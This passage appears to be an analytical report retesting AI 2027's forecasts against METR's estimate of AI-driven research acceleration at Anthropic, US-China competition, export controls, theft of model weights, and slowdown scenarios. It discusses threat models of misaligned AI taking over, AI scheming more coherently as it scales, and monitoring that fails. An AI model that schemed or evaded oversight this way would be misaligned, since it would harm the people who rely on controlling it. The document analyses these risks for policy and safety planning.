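A separate survey points to slower growth. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The part above 1 therefore doubled about every seven months. Combined with Kokotajlo's other inputs, that rate puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in February 2029. Respondents expected the multiplier to reach only 2.5 by March 2027, which would be slower still. But the question covered the value of all their work, and coding speed can rise faster than that value.

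The August update also included a method based on AI companies' revenue, and the dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue were similar. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. But the methods only set how much progress the Automated Coder requires. All three then rely on the same model to calculate how quickly AI companies make that progress, so an error in that calculation would move all the dates together.

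### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the forecasters made a much larger change. They said the biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

#### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the analysis.

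METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

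METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR thought other causes had played a larger role in late 2025.

#### From twice as fast to 1.7

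Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to treat the causes of the acceleration as factors that multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The table shows AI's factor for other values that METR's uncertainty allows.

| Total acceleration | If AI caused 80% of it | If AI caused 50% of it |
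|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

The estimate that AI speeds up progress at one company by a factor of 1.7 puts that speedup five months ahead of AI 2027, even though the August grading found reality moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Both can be true because most of the grades concerned benchmarks, revenue and computing power. In February, the speedup had been one of the measures on which reality lagged behind the scenario.

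It was also far more than the forecasters had expected. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speedup of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance.

A forecaster should change their mind less after such a surprise if the measurement might be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster gives the model an 80% chance of being right, and expects a speedup this large with 4% probability if the model is right and 40% if it is wrong. If METR's figure is certainly correct, the model's chance of being right falls to 29%. If METR had a 20% chance of getting this figure even when the true speedup was much smaller, the model's chance of being right falls only to 64%.

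The 1.7 applies to all progress, not only to the work of researchers, so it implies a larger increase in that work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose that half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. To double total progress with computing power growing as before, a company has to improve its algorithms three times as fast (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress, labour has to increase ninefold (3²).

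Cotra's range for the initial doubling is about four to nine. Her estimate for October 2026 is about ten, because Anthropic had been using up easy ideas at the faster rate for months and needed ever more help from AI to keep up that pace. Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of about 12. But in July, METR (2026) had reached a much lower figure from an eightfold increase in code output. If coding had taken up half of researchers' time, the same kind of formula gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8. METR's figure is on the low side because it assumed that AI helped only with code, but AI would need to be very useful in the rest of research to close the gap.

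#### The extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's self-reported speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in research speedup per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
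| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Some methods give two dates because they depend on another choice. The research taste method gives one date with fixed parameters and the other when the forecasters allow for uncertainty about them. The method based on the Epoch index gives December if staff's reports of past speedups are accurate, and July if AI had hardly helped a year earlier, since the same gain would then have happened faster. Davidson's model assumes that software progress can accelerate without more chips, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

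Several of the methods are cautious in that they ignore further speedup from automation. The last method includes it, so it gives the earliest date. But under 4% of even Kokotajlo's simulations had reached a speedup of 1.7, so this forecast comes from a small and unusual group of runs. In the middle run of this group, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the speedup grew more slowly in the remaining simulations.

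The six dates cluster around late 2027, but most of the methods depend on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's reports about itself, or on both, so the dates aren't independent evidence. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps, or if the company is unusual, several dates will be wrong in the same direction.

#### What the model got wrong

The forecasters looked for changes to the model's parameters or structure that would have made it predict 1.7, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerned coding by AI close to the Automated Coder threshold. The median surviving simulation suggests that the model may also have underestimated AI's research taste.

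The largest part of the December 2025 correction had lowered the speedup AI provides *before* it automates coding. If METR is right, the corrected model set that speedup much too low. The corrections were still justified, since the old code contained a bug and ideas do get harder to find. But fixing known mistakes doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because some may have been offsetting mistakes that nobody had found. The November forecast rests mainly on a measured acceleration at one company, so its return to 2027 doesn't vindicate the April 2025 argument, which extended a curve of time horizons.

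### How strong is the evidence from Anthropic?

#### One company and one index

The acceleration shrinks from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. With an acceleration of 1.4 and an 80% share, AI's contribution is only 1.3. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so on that reading the result was hardly a surprise.

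Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's public models had largely caught up by November, although its internal figures on automated research looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. This is hard to explain if AI uplift now decides which company is ahead. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

Anthropic's scores might also reflect a single jump. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady growth. The unreleased models METR included rule out a jump with no change in the growth rate. But dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. This matters for extrapolation because a company can't count on another jump every year.

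#### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for *training*, but Tadepalli points out that it didn't publicly rule out faster growth in computing power for *experiments*. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but came to think that computing power for experiments was about as important as AI uplift in explaining the acceleration.

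That is a good objection to the 80% figure, though his own numbers support only a weaker version of it. In the model by Greenblatt that he uses, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, which is about a third of a doubling in speed. To account for half a doubling, Anthropic would have needed roughly three times the trend amount, assuming each further doubling of computing power has the same effect. Anthropic may have had that much, but outsiders can't check.

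#### Self-reports

The reported speedup of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the answers were little help in judging the level of risk.

Tadepalli tests such speedup estimates by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI models. His figures imply that making every researcher seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and wait for one another. He calculates that if AI made its researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than lose its best models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

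OpenAI put a similar question to its own staff. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to avoid going back from the latest AI to GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, this corresponds to a speedup of only 1.3, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. But this comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was higher. Still, asking people what they would give up is a better method than asking them for a multiplier, and Anthropic's staff could answer the same question.

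#### Redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out. It also said much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation. Cotra notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot check the step from 2 to 1.7.

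Outside access to Anthropic's private evidence made the public picture more alarming, so hidden evidence doesn't necessarily mean that an estimate is too high. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

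How much METR's report surprised people also depended partly on what they had already read. Mowshowitz had expected something like this, because six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. For a reader who believed that figure, the report was a modest update.

#### Messy work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months and the gap stays constant, AI would reach a given horizon on real work about 20 months after reaching it on benchmarks. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

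This weakens the time horizon evidence behind the April revision more than it weakens METR's estimate, which measures how fast models improve rather than how long they can work alone. But METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so neither shows how soon AI can handle the vaguer parts of research, such as deciding what is worth trying.

#### Arrival and takeoff

Someone who accepts METR's figures still should not move every date by the same amount. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

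The report made him think that gains in AI capability add much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind only a little about whether labour can do much without more chips. A doubling of the pace shows that a shortage of chips doesn't prevent every large speedup, but the shortage could still limit progress at three or five times the old pace. He also argues that if AI did not cause most of the acceleration, a given amount of research must now produce more progress, which also strengthens the loop of AI improving itself. So a sceptic who accepts that progress has sped up, but doesn't accept METR's 80%, still has some reason to expect a faster takeoff.

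## Retesting the conclusions about racing: the lead over China, theft and decisive advantage

The November update moved the authors' forecasts back to 2027, but researchers still disagreed about the dates. Later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. A government that accepts either estimate has to plan for both early and late dates.

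The grid below tests the conclusions about racing in six cases, which combine three arrival dates for automated coding (2027, around 2030 or the mid-2030s) with two lengths for the takeoff that follows (about a year or several years). The grid also covers controls on chip exports, the policy Americans most often propose for keeping the lead. "Could reverse" means that the opposite may become true, for example that China is ahead.

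| Conclusion | 2027, one year | 2027, several years | 2030, one year | 2030, several years | Mid-2030s, one year | Mid-2030s, several years | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US leads by only a few months | Holds | Holds at first | Weakens | Weakens | Could reverse | Could reverse | Gap between rivals |
| Chip controls protect the lead | Weakens | Holds | Holds | Weakens | Could reverse | Could reverse | Arrival date |
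| Stolen weights can erase the lead | Holds | Holds at first | May weaken | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Time institutions need |
| The first to superintelligence gains a decisive advantage | Holds | Weakens | Holds | Weakens | Holds | Weakens | Takeoff length, compared with the gap |
| Racing makes developers cut corners | Holds | Weakens | Holds | Weakens | Holds | Weakens | Gap between rivals |

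### How large is the lead?

AI 2027's forecast that China would be six months behind the US in mid-2026 was a good one. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, benchmarked DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a range of four to 14 months. In October Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

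Some analysts thought the lead had disappeared in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the belief that China lagged by six to eight months. The American and British governments tested K3's hacking ability and placed it about six months behind. That estimate is also uncertain, because CAISI, the American tester, based its K3 score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

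Distillation may explain part of this disagreement. In a distillation attack, a company sends a rival's model up to millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, said this lets Chinese companies copy part, but not all, of the training process. A distilled model could therefore match the original on common tasks and do worse on rarer ones. The Decoder suggests this is one reason K3 did poorly at exploiting software flaws.

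The lag of K3's successor fits the older estimates. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) claimed that the scenario was wrong to put China one to three months behind. A commenter, StanislavKrym, replied that the gap in the scenario is that small only after Agent-2 is stolen. He added that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index, a score that an American model first exceeded exactly six months earlier, on 23 April.

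The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in test scores or in time. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance. If the best score on a test rises by half a point a month, a gap of 2.7 points is more than five months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to measure the gap in time, because what matters strategically is how long one country has an ability before the other gets it.

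Even a gap measured in months can mislead when progress speeds up. Suppose that American companies are now improving their models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, while Chinese companies stay at the old pace. In the next twelve months, Chinese companies would make only as much progress as American companies now make in six. A six-month lag would become a twelve-month lag even if Chinese companies made no mistakes. The public comparisons can't rule this out because they cover only released models, and the leading companies also have unreleased ones.

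#### Who has the lead?

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project published its new model, that he didn't expect any one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in AI 2027, where its competitors are three to nine months behind. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are only weeks apart, a company that stops for two months to check its AI falls behind an American rival, even if the United States is six months ahead of China.

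The same distinction matters for computing power. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China. But if four American companies split the American total equally and China put all of its computing power into one project, each American company would have only about 1.75 times as much as the Chinese project. The ratio is similar in the scenario, where DeepCent has about half as much computing power as OpenBrain.

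ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses why these ratios may matter more than the capability gap. That becomes more plausible once AI does the research, because computing power then determines both how many researchers a company has and how many experiments they can run. If two countries had equally good models but one could run seven times as many copies, that country would progress faster.

### Export controls and the arrival date

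The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected the capability gap to widen as the controls increasingly hindered China. A year later, it hadn't clearly widened. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models (those anyone can download, many of them Chinese) were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. The first sign of widening came in November 2026, when *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on them.

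So the controls may have taken about four years to affect the gap, if they have affected it at all. One reason is that Chinese firms get around them. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that allies enforce the rules unevenly and that the restrictions cost American firms money.

Analysts draw different lessons from this. McGuire thinks cutting off China's access to American chips would work because China is becoming more dependent on them. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that such measures might gain time but can't replace investment in talent, education and research. Brookings points out that Chinese companies are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft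 spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If money is the tighter limit, relaxing or tightening the controls would affect China less than their supporters expect.

The later the arrival date, the longer small differences in growth can build up. Suppose the United States has seven times China's computing power at the end of 2026 and multiplies its own by 2.5 each year (an invented rate).

| Yearly growth of China's computing power | US advantage at the end of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2034 |
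|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, under effective controls | 8.8 times | 14 times | 42 times |
| 2.5-fold | 7 times | 7 times | 7 times |
| 3-fold, with its own chip industry | 5.8 times | 4.1 times | 1.6 times |

If AI automates coding in 2027 and the takeoff lasts one year, new export controls on chips come too late to change much, because companies have already installed or ordered many of the chips they will use. A government can still act quickly against distillation and the use of chips rented abroad. If the takeoff lasts several years, the chips a government withholds in 2027 will matter before the takeoff ends.

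Export controls have the best chance of working if automated coding arrives around 2030. By then China will have gone without several generations of chips, and its own supply will probably still be inadequate. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which it is not allowed to sell to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Producing chips in large numbers would take longer.

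By the mid-2030s, the controls could have the opposite of their intended effect, because they give China a strong reason to build its own industry and eight or nine years may be enough to do it. A government that expects powerful AI to arrive late therefore can't assume that the present ratio of computing power will last. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies and so has a commercial interest in the controls, argues for tightening them with two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with China close behind. Those scenarios are useful to someone who expects powerful AI in the late 2020s, but they are little help in predicting who will lead in 2035.

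### Can companies secure the weights in time?

AI 2027 rates protection against theft on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. OpenBrain starts 2026 at the second level, which stops ordinary attacks but not determined ones. It is working towards the third, which protects against insiders and the best criminal groups. Only the fourth and fifth levels protect against states, and OpenBrain is far from reaching either.

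Real companies seem to have similar problems. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a small security company, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change there as proof. This doesn't show that Hacktron could have taken the weights, but a state intelligence service with more time and money can probably get further.

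Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and might be able to steal the weights. The weights of a large model are enormous files, so a company can limit where it keeps them and watch for large transfers. The recipe is much smaller, consisting of code, settings and lessons from failed experiments. Many employees need some of it to do their jobs, and a spy could memorize the most valuable parts.

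A stolen training recipe is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief still has to train the model, and China has less computing power for that. Stolen weights can be used at once but become outdated as the victim trains better models. This difference disappears once the stolen model is a superhuman researcher, because it can work out a better recipe for the thief. Harjas argues that such a theft would therefore come at the worst time, when American companies most need to use their lead for safety work.

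In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the problem. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen. He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks companies should stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, a company that saw its AI going wrong might be unable to slow down, because China could have the same AI.

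Some security weaknesses take longer to fix than others. A company can reduce the number of people with access to the weights in weeks. Vetting thousands of employees takes longer, and replacing insecure hardware may have to wait for a new generation of chips. If protecting the weights from theft by a state takes four years (an invented figure) and companies start in January 2027, they finish in January 2031. That is too late for a short takeoff in 2027 and probably too late for one in 2030. If a takeoff starts in 2030 and lasts several years, the protection would be in place for the later part of it. It would be in place well before a takeoff in the mid-2030s.

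As with a treaty, the later arrival of advanced AI helps prevent theft only if developers start working on security early. Competition gives them a reason to wait, because restricting who can see the code also slows down the people writing it.

The closer race that Kokotajlo expects would make theft harder to prevent, because a thief needs to steal from only one company. If three companies have similar models and each has a 30% chance (also an invented number) of having its weights stolen, independently of the others, the chance that at least one loses them is 66%. A government that wants to protect the American lead therefore has to secure every leading company, including the one that has invested least in security.

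### How much is a six-month lead worth?

In the scenario, AI's progress multiplier rises from 4 to 2,000 between automated coding and superintelligence. That is a 500-fold increase. Suppose that it grows at a steady exponential rate, and that a rival follows the same path six months behind. If *g* is the gap and *T* is the length of the takeoff, then at the moment the leader reaches superintelligence the rival's multiplier is

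2,000 ÷ 500^(*g*/*T*).

| Gap between rivals | Rival's multiplier, one-year takeoff | Rival's multiplier, five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 89 | 1,074 |
| Two months, as after the theft in AI 2027 | 710 | 1,626 |

If takeoff lasts one year, a rival six months behind is only halfway through when the leader finishes, and the leader's AI does research 22 times as fast as the rival's. If takeoff lasts five years, the same lag leaves the rival 90% of the way through, and the leader's AI is less than twice as fast. The theft matters most in the one-year takeoff, where it cuts the leader's speed advantage from a factor of 22 to a factor of 2.8.

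Assuming steady growth probably understates the contrast. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the April 2025 forecast, the rival's multiplier in the one-year case is only 14, and the rival doesn't yet have an AI that can replace its human researchers. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long, as with the median parameters of December 2025, the rival's multiplier in the five-year case is about 1,450.

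The arrival date doesn't appear in the formula, but it can still affect the result by changing the size of the lead. A lead that grew to eighteen months by 2030 would be worth more than a six-month lead in 2027, as long as the takeoff was less than three times as long. Eighteen months in a three-year takeoff is worth as much as six months in a one-year takeoff.

A 22-fold advantage in research may not be decisive. Unless the leader stops it, the rival reaches superintelligence six months later, so the leader has to turn its advantage into power over the rival within those months. Cyberattacks might work that quickly. New weapons need factories, and Lifland told AXRP that in the scenario the rapid growth of robots and factories comes in 2028, after the intelligence explosion of 2027. The leader would also have to neutralise China's nuclear weapons or accept the risk that China uses them.

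The conclusion therefore holds only if the takeoff is short and software can defeat an armed country quickly enough. But as Alexander suggested, China might consider attacking American data centres to prevent a decisive advantage. It could do so even if its fear was mistaken, though it would have much less reason to if it expected a five-year takeoff.

### Does racing make developers cut corners?

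Suppose a developer wants to spend two months checking whether its newest AI is safe. If its closest rival is six months behind, it can run the check and stay ahead. If the rival is two months behind, the check would use up the whole lead, so the developer has to choose between them, as OpenBrain does in October 2027. If two American companies are three weeks apart, neither can run the check without falling behind, whatever China does.

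The check sets a company back less when takeoff is longer. By the formula above, a two-month delay near the end of a one-year takeoff leaves a company with an AI 2.8 times slower at research than it would have had. In a five-year takeoff, the same delay leaves it with an AI only 1.2 times slower. Customers may still leave for a better model, so commercial pressure remains, but a company can accept losing some customers more easily than losing control of the future.

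The arrival date matters less for the conclusions about racing. If AI automates coding in 2035, researchers will have had more time to develop quick and reliable checks, and developers in a race are more likely to have time for quick checks. That would reduce the damage from racing, but developers would still be tempted to skip the checks altogether.

Little direct evidence supports the conclusion. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers avoided every precaution that would slow them down much. Sullivan warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety. Both remarks support the idea that safety takes time, but neither shows that developers would take that time if they had no rivals. Lifland and colleagues think companies aren't on track to align a superhuman researcher, but this could be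 true simply because the problem is hard.

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* claims that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones. If so, the reason may be that whoever is behind takes the least care over safety, but there are several other possible explanations, including a shortage of money and different priorities. The difference would still give supporters of racing one of their better arguments.

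### The case for racing

#### If AI arrives soon

Someone who expects automated coding in 2027 and a one-year takeoff can argue that American companies should make their lead over China as large as possible. On this view, a developer will reach superintelligence by 2028, which leaves no time to build the institutions that would make everyone stop. If the first developer gains a decisive advantage, it should be a careful one under a democratic government. Chinese companies take fewer precautions and tend to release their weights, which would give dangerous abilities to anyone with the hardware to run them. The American lead is also the only source of time for safety work.

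Much of this is reasonable, but it supports having a lead more than it supports going faster. Harjas replies that if a company races to build an automated researcher under present security, China may steal it. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, it doesn't matter much which country built it. A lead helps with safety only if the company eventually uses it to slow down, which will be hard while it is racing American competitors.

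This reply depends on theft being likely. If China can steal only the recipe and has a seventh of the computing power, American companies might keep most of their lead after a theft, which would make the argument for racing somewhat stronger. A government could help preserve the lead without speeding up, by making it harder for China to catch up. It could secure the weights, stop distillation and cut off China's access to rented chips.

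It is also unclear how hard China is racing towards superintelligence. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but mostly don't yet think in terms of superintelligence. However, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Attitudes can also change quickly, and an American sprint might change them.

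#### If AI arrives late

The argument for racing on long timelines is that advantages accumulate. CNAS describes a cycle in which more computing power produces better models and more experiments, which make it harder for other countries to catch up. Wang adds that American companies earn far more revenue than Chinese ones and use it to attract talented researchers, many of them from China. If automated coding is ten years away, a country that builds on these strengths now could lead by years instead of months when it arrives. That country could then slow down for safety without worrying about being overtaken.

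This is a better argument for investment than for rushing out new models. A model trained in 2027 will be worth little in 2035, and Chinese companies will probably have matched it within a year. Power stations, chip factories and trained researchers stay useful longer. But China can use the same years to build chips and train engineers, so starting early doesn't guarantee a larger lead.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are already pursuing progress in areas other than frontier models, partly because of their constraints and partly because Beijing wants them to. If advanced AI arrives late and takeoff is slow, a country could lead in frontier models and still fall behind in putting AI to use. American policymakers would miss this if they measured success by who has the best model.

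Racing for a decade would also harm relations with China. Kokotajlo and Erdil, whose forecasts are more than a decade apart, agreed in their conversation with Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a global treaty on superintelligence. Export controls are hard to reconcile with that advice, especially on long timelines, where the controls are also most likely to have lost their effect by the time automated coding arrives.

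## Retesting the conclusions about slowing down: alignment time, agreements and government readiness

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the United States has an obedient superintelligence six months after the vote to stop using Agent-4. For that to happen, officials have to act on inconclusive warning signs, the company needs a large enough lead to slow down, and its researchers have to make enough progress on alignment within months. The government also has to be able to step in, as it does when the president gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power.

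The table gives rough judgements of how likely each of these is in the six cases used to test the conclusions about racing.

| What the slowdown needs | 2027, one year | 2027, several years | 2030, one year | 2030, several years | Mid-2030s, one year | Mid-2030s, several years | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that officials believe | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely | Time spent with AI that is close to dangerous |
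| A lead long enough to spend | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Unclear | Unclear | Gap between rivals |
| Enough progress on alignment | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Difficulty of alignment |
| A government able to act | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Likely if it starts early | Likely if it starts early | Likely if it starts early | Time institutions need |

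### Evidence that officials believe

A later arrival date gives researchers more years to look for misalignment, but they would spend most of those years studying AI too weak to show the problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander suggests that AI may become gradually less aligned on the way to superintelligence, because it will act more independently, scheme more coherently and face more situations unlike its training. If so, an official who watches well-behaved AI from 2027 to 2034 learns little about the system that automates research in 2035, and may become complacent. The official would learn much more from a long takeoff, which provides a few years with AI that is already close to dangerous.

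The evidence also has to reach people outside the company, which took a whistleblower in AI 2027. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more radical remedy from the AI Futures Project's second scenario. Everyone can see roughly anything that an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and can run the same experiments. A government could require a weaker version of this now, regardless of when it expects advanced AI to arrive.

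However, people with access to the information may still not believe it. In some of the imagined failures in the same scenario's appendix, the monitoring works, but the people in charge approve a dangerous system anyway because they are too confident in their own project.

### Spending a lead on alignment

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes how companies might use a short lead if nobody can stop the race. The safety-minded companies at the front would pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed, perhaps two months or six, and put their most advanced AI to work on alignment. They would then release a superintelligence just before the next company could. Alexander prefers a global pause and treats this plan as the fallback. He criticizes people who would give up the fallback by urging careful companies to stop on their own, with no plan for what happens if everyone else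 continues.

Extra years before AI automates coding don't lengthen the pause a leading developer can take for alignment work unless its lead over competitors also grows. Alignment research done in those years could make the pause more productive, but only if methods developed on weaker AI still work on more capable systems.

Whether a few months would be enough depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and the scenario's authors disagree about that far more than about dates. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports their estimates of the chance that a misaligned AI takes over if the leading company spends part of its lead on safety. Larsen and Kokotajlo say roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean about 50%, Halstead about a third, and Greenblatt about 20%.

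### Plan A, the authors' own retest

In July 2026 the same group, now including Greenblatt, published a second scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, with a later default date. *AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends a policy and forecasts that policy's effects.

According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention. In the scenario's slightly slower race branch, as Hamamoto reports it, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence follows in early 2031. The scenario therefore delays automated coding by about three years but keeps a takeoff of about a year, so it tests the fourth column of the table.

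#### From a crude pause to a regulated climb

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 the American president proposes to China that the two countries stop racing, and China accepts. The first stage of the agreement is simple enough to set up quickly. Chipmakers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, though companies can keep running their existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.

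Research resumes in 2030 under an international regime. Almost all of the research is public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The regime slows progress whenever it isn't confident about safety. It also steers companies towards adding chips instead of finding better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm that has leaked.

AI matches top human experts in 2035, and the regime then holds capabilities at that level for five years. During that time, those systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by AI from other companies and countries. Cautious progress towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

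In *AI 2040*, neither government has to trust the other, because cheating would put its own chips at risk. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, America and Canada would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. The same applies in reverse to the American chips in Mongolia. *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

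#### How long verification takes, and how long a deal can last

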